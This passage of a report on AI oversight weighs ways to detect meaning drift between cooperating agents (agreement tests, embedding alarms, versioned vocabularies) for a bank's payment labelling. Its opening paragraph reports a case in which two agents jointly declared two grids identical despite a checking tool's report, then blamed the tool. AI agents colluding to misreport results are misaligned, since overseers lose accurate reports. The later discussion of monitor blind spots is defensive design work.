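The procedure does not guard against both agents making the same mistake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents that work together can gradually adapt to each other's reading of a task until both have departed from what the people in charge intended. In an example from *PARLEY* (2026), a set of cooperative puzzles, two agents had to make two grids identical. When a checking tool reported one remaining difference, the agents supported each other, declaring that the grids matched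 perfectly and blaming the tool.

Agents like these would easily pass a test of mutual agreement. A bank could add its own staff as a third judge and apply the same bound to each agent's contradictions with the staff. To preserve the original meaning, it could also use payments that people labelled on the day of signing. Both options need human work, but 59 payments per term is manageable.

### Embedding distance as an alarm

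Some developers propose using embeddings to detect drift instead. In *Scaling Multi-agent Systems* (2026), software between the agents extracts the concepts from each message and computes their cosine similarity to a shared stock of valid concepts. It rejects or translates messages that don't fit. This check takes little compute and can run on every message, while a behavioural test requires a supply of cases and interrupts the agents.

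Comparing embeddings can miss a difference in meaning when two agents send the same words. "Flag high-risk cases" has the same embedding whether the receiving agent flags 100 payments or 20. Embeddings can also change because of noise or a change of topic while the meaning stays the same. And unlike a contradiction rate of 5%, an embedding distance of 0.1 doesn't show how many payments would change label.

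*Recursive Governance* points out that a model update can shift the embeddings of an agent's reasoning, so that comparisons with the old baseline produce false alarms or false reassurance. A stable score also doesn't prove that the answers are correct. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) measures the distance between an agent's successive answers and notes that it can be small because the agents have settled on a shared error.

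Embeddings can still help operators decide what to test. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) argues that questioning a model gives an incomplete picture and that statistical patterns in its ordinary output can reveal more. If the words around "high-risk" in the agents' messages change suddenly, an operator could test that term sooner than planned, but a month without such a change would not justify skipping a test.

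### Shared definitions

Other proposals standardize the text of a definition but do not test how agents apply it. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) describes a "semantic handshake", in which two agents agree on a numbered version of a shared vocabulary before exchanging messages. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) likewise calls for stable identifiers for concepts and versioned translations between vocabularies.

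*The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) reports that, during trials of an industrial system, nothing prevented one agent from using version 1 of a description of a factory's stations while another used version 2. A handshake would catch this mismatch but not a case where two agents apply the same version differently, so it complements behavioural tests. A certificate should also record which version of the definition the agents had.

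Agents may also manage without some agreed terms. In reference games, one player describes a picture so that another can pick it out. People who play repeatedly settle on private labels that rarely exceed seven tokens. According to *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), language-model agents succeed without such labels by writing a full description each time, sometimes more than 30 tokens long. Agents that handle payments could likewise state a measurable criterion in each instruction instead of writing "high-risk".
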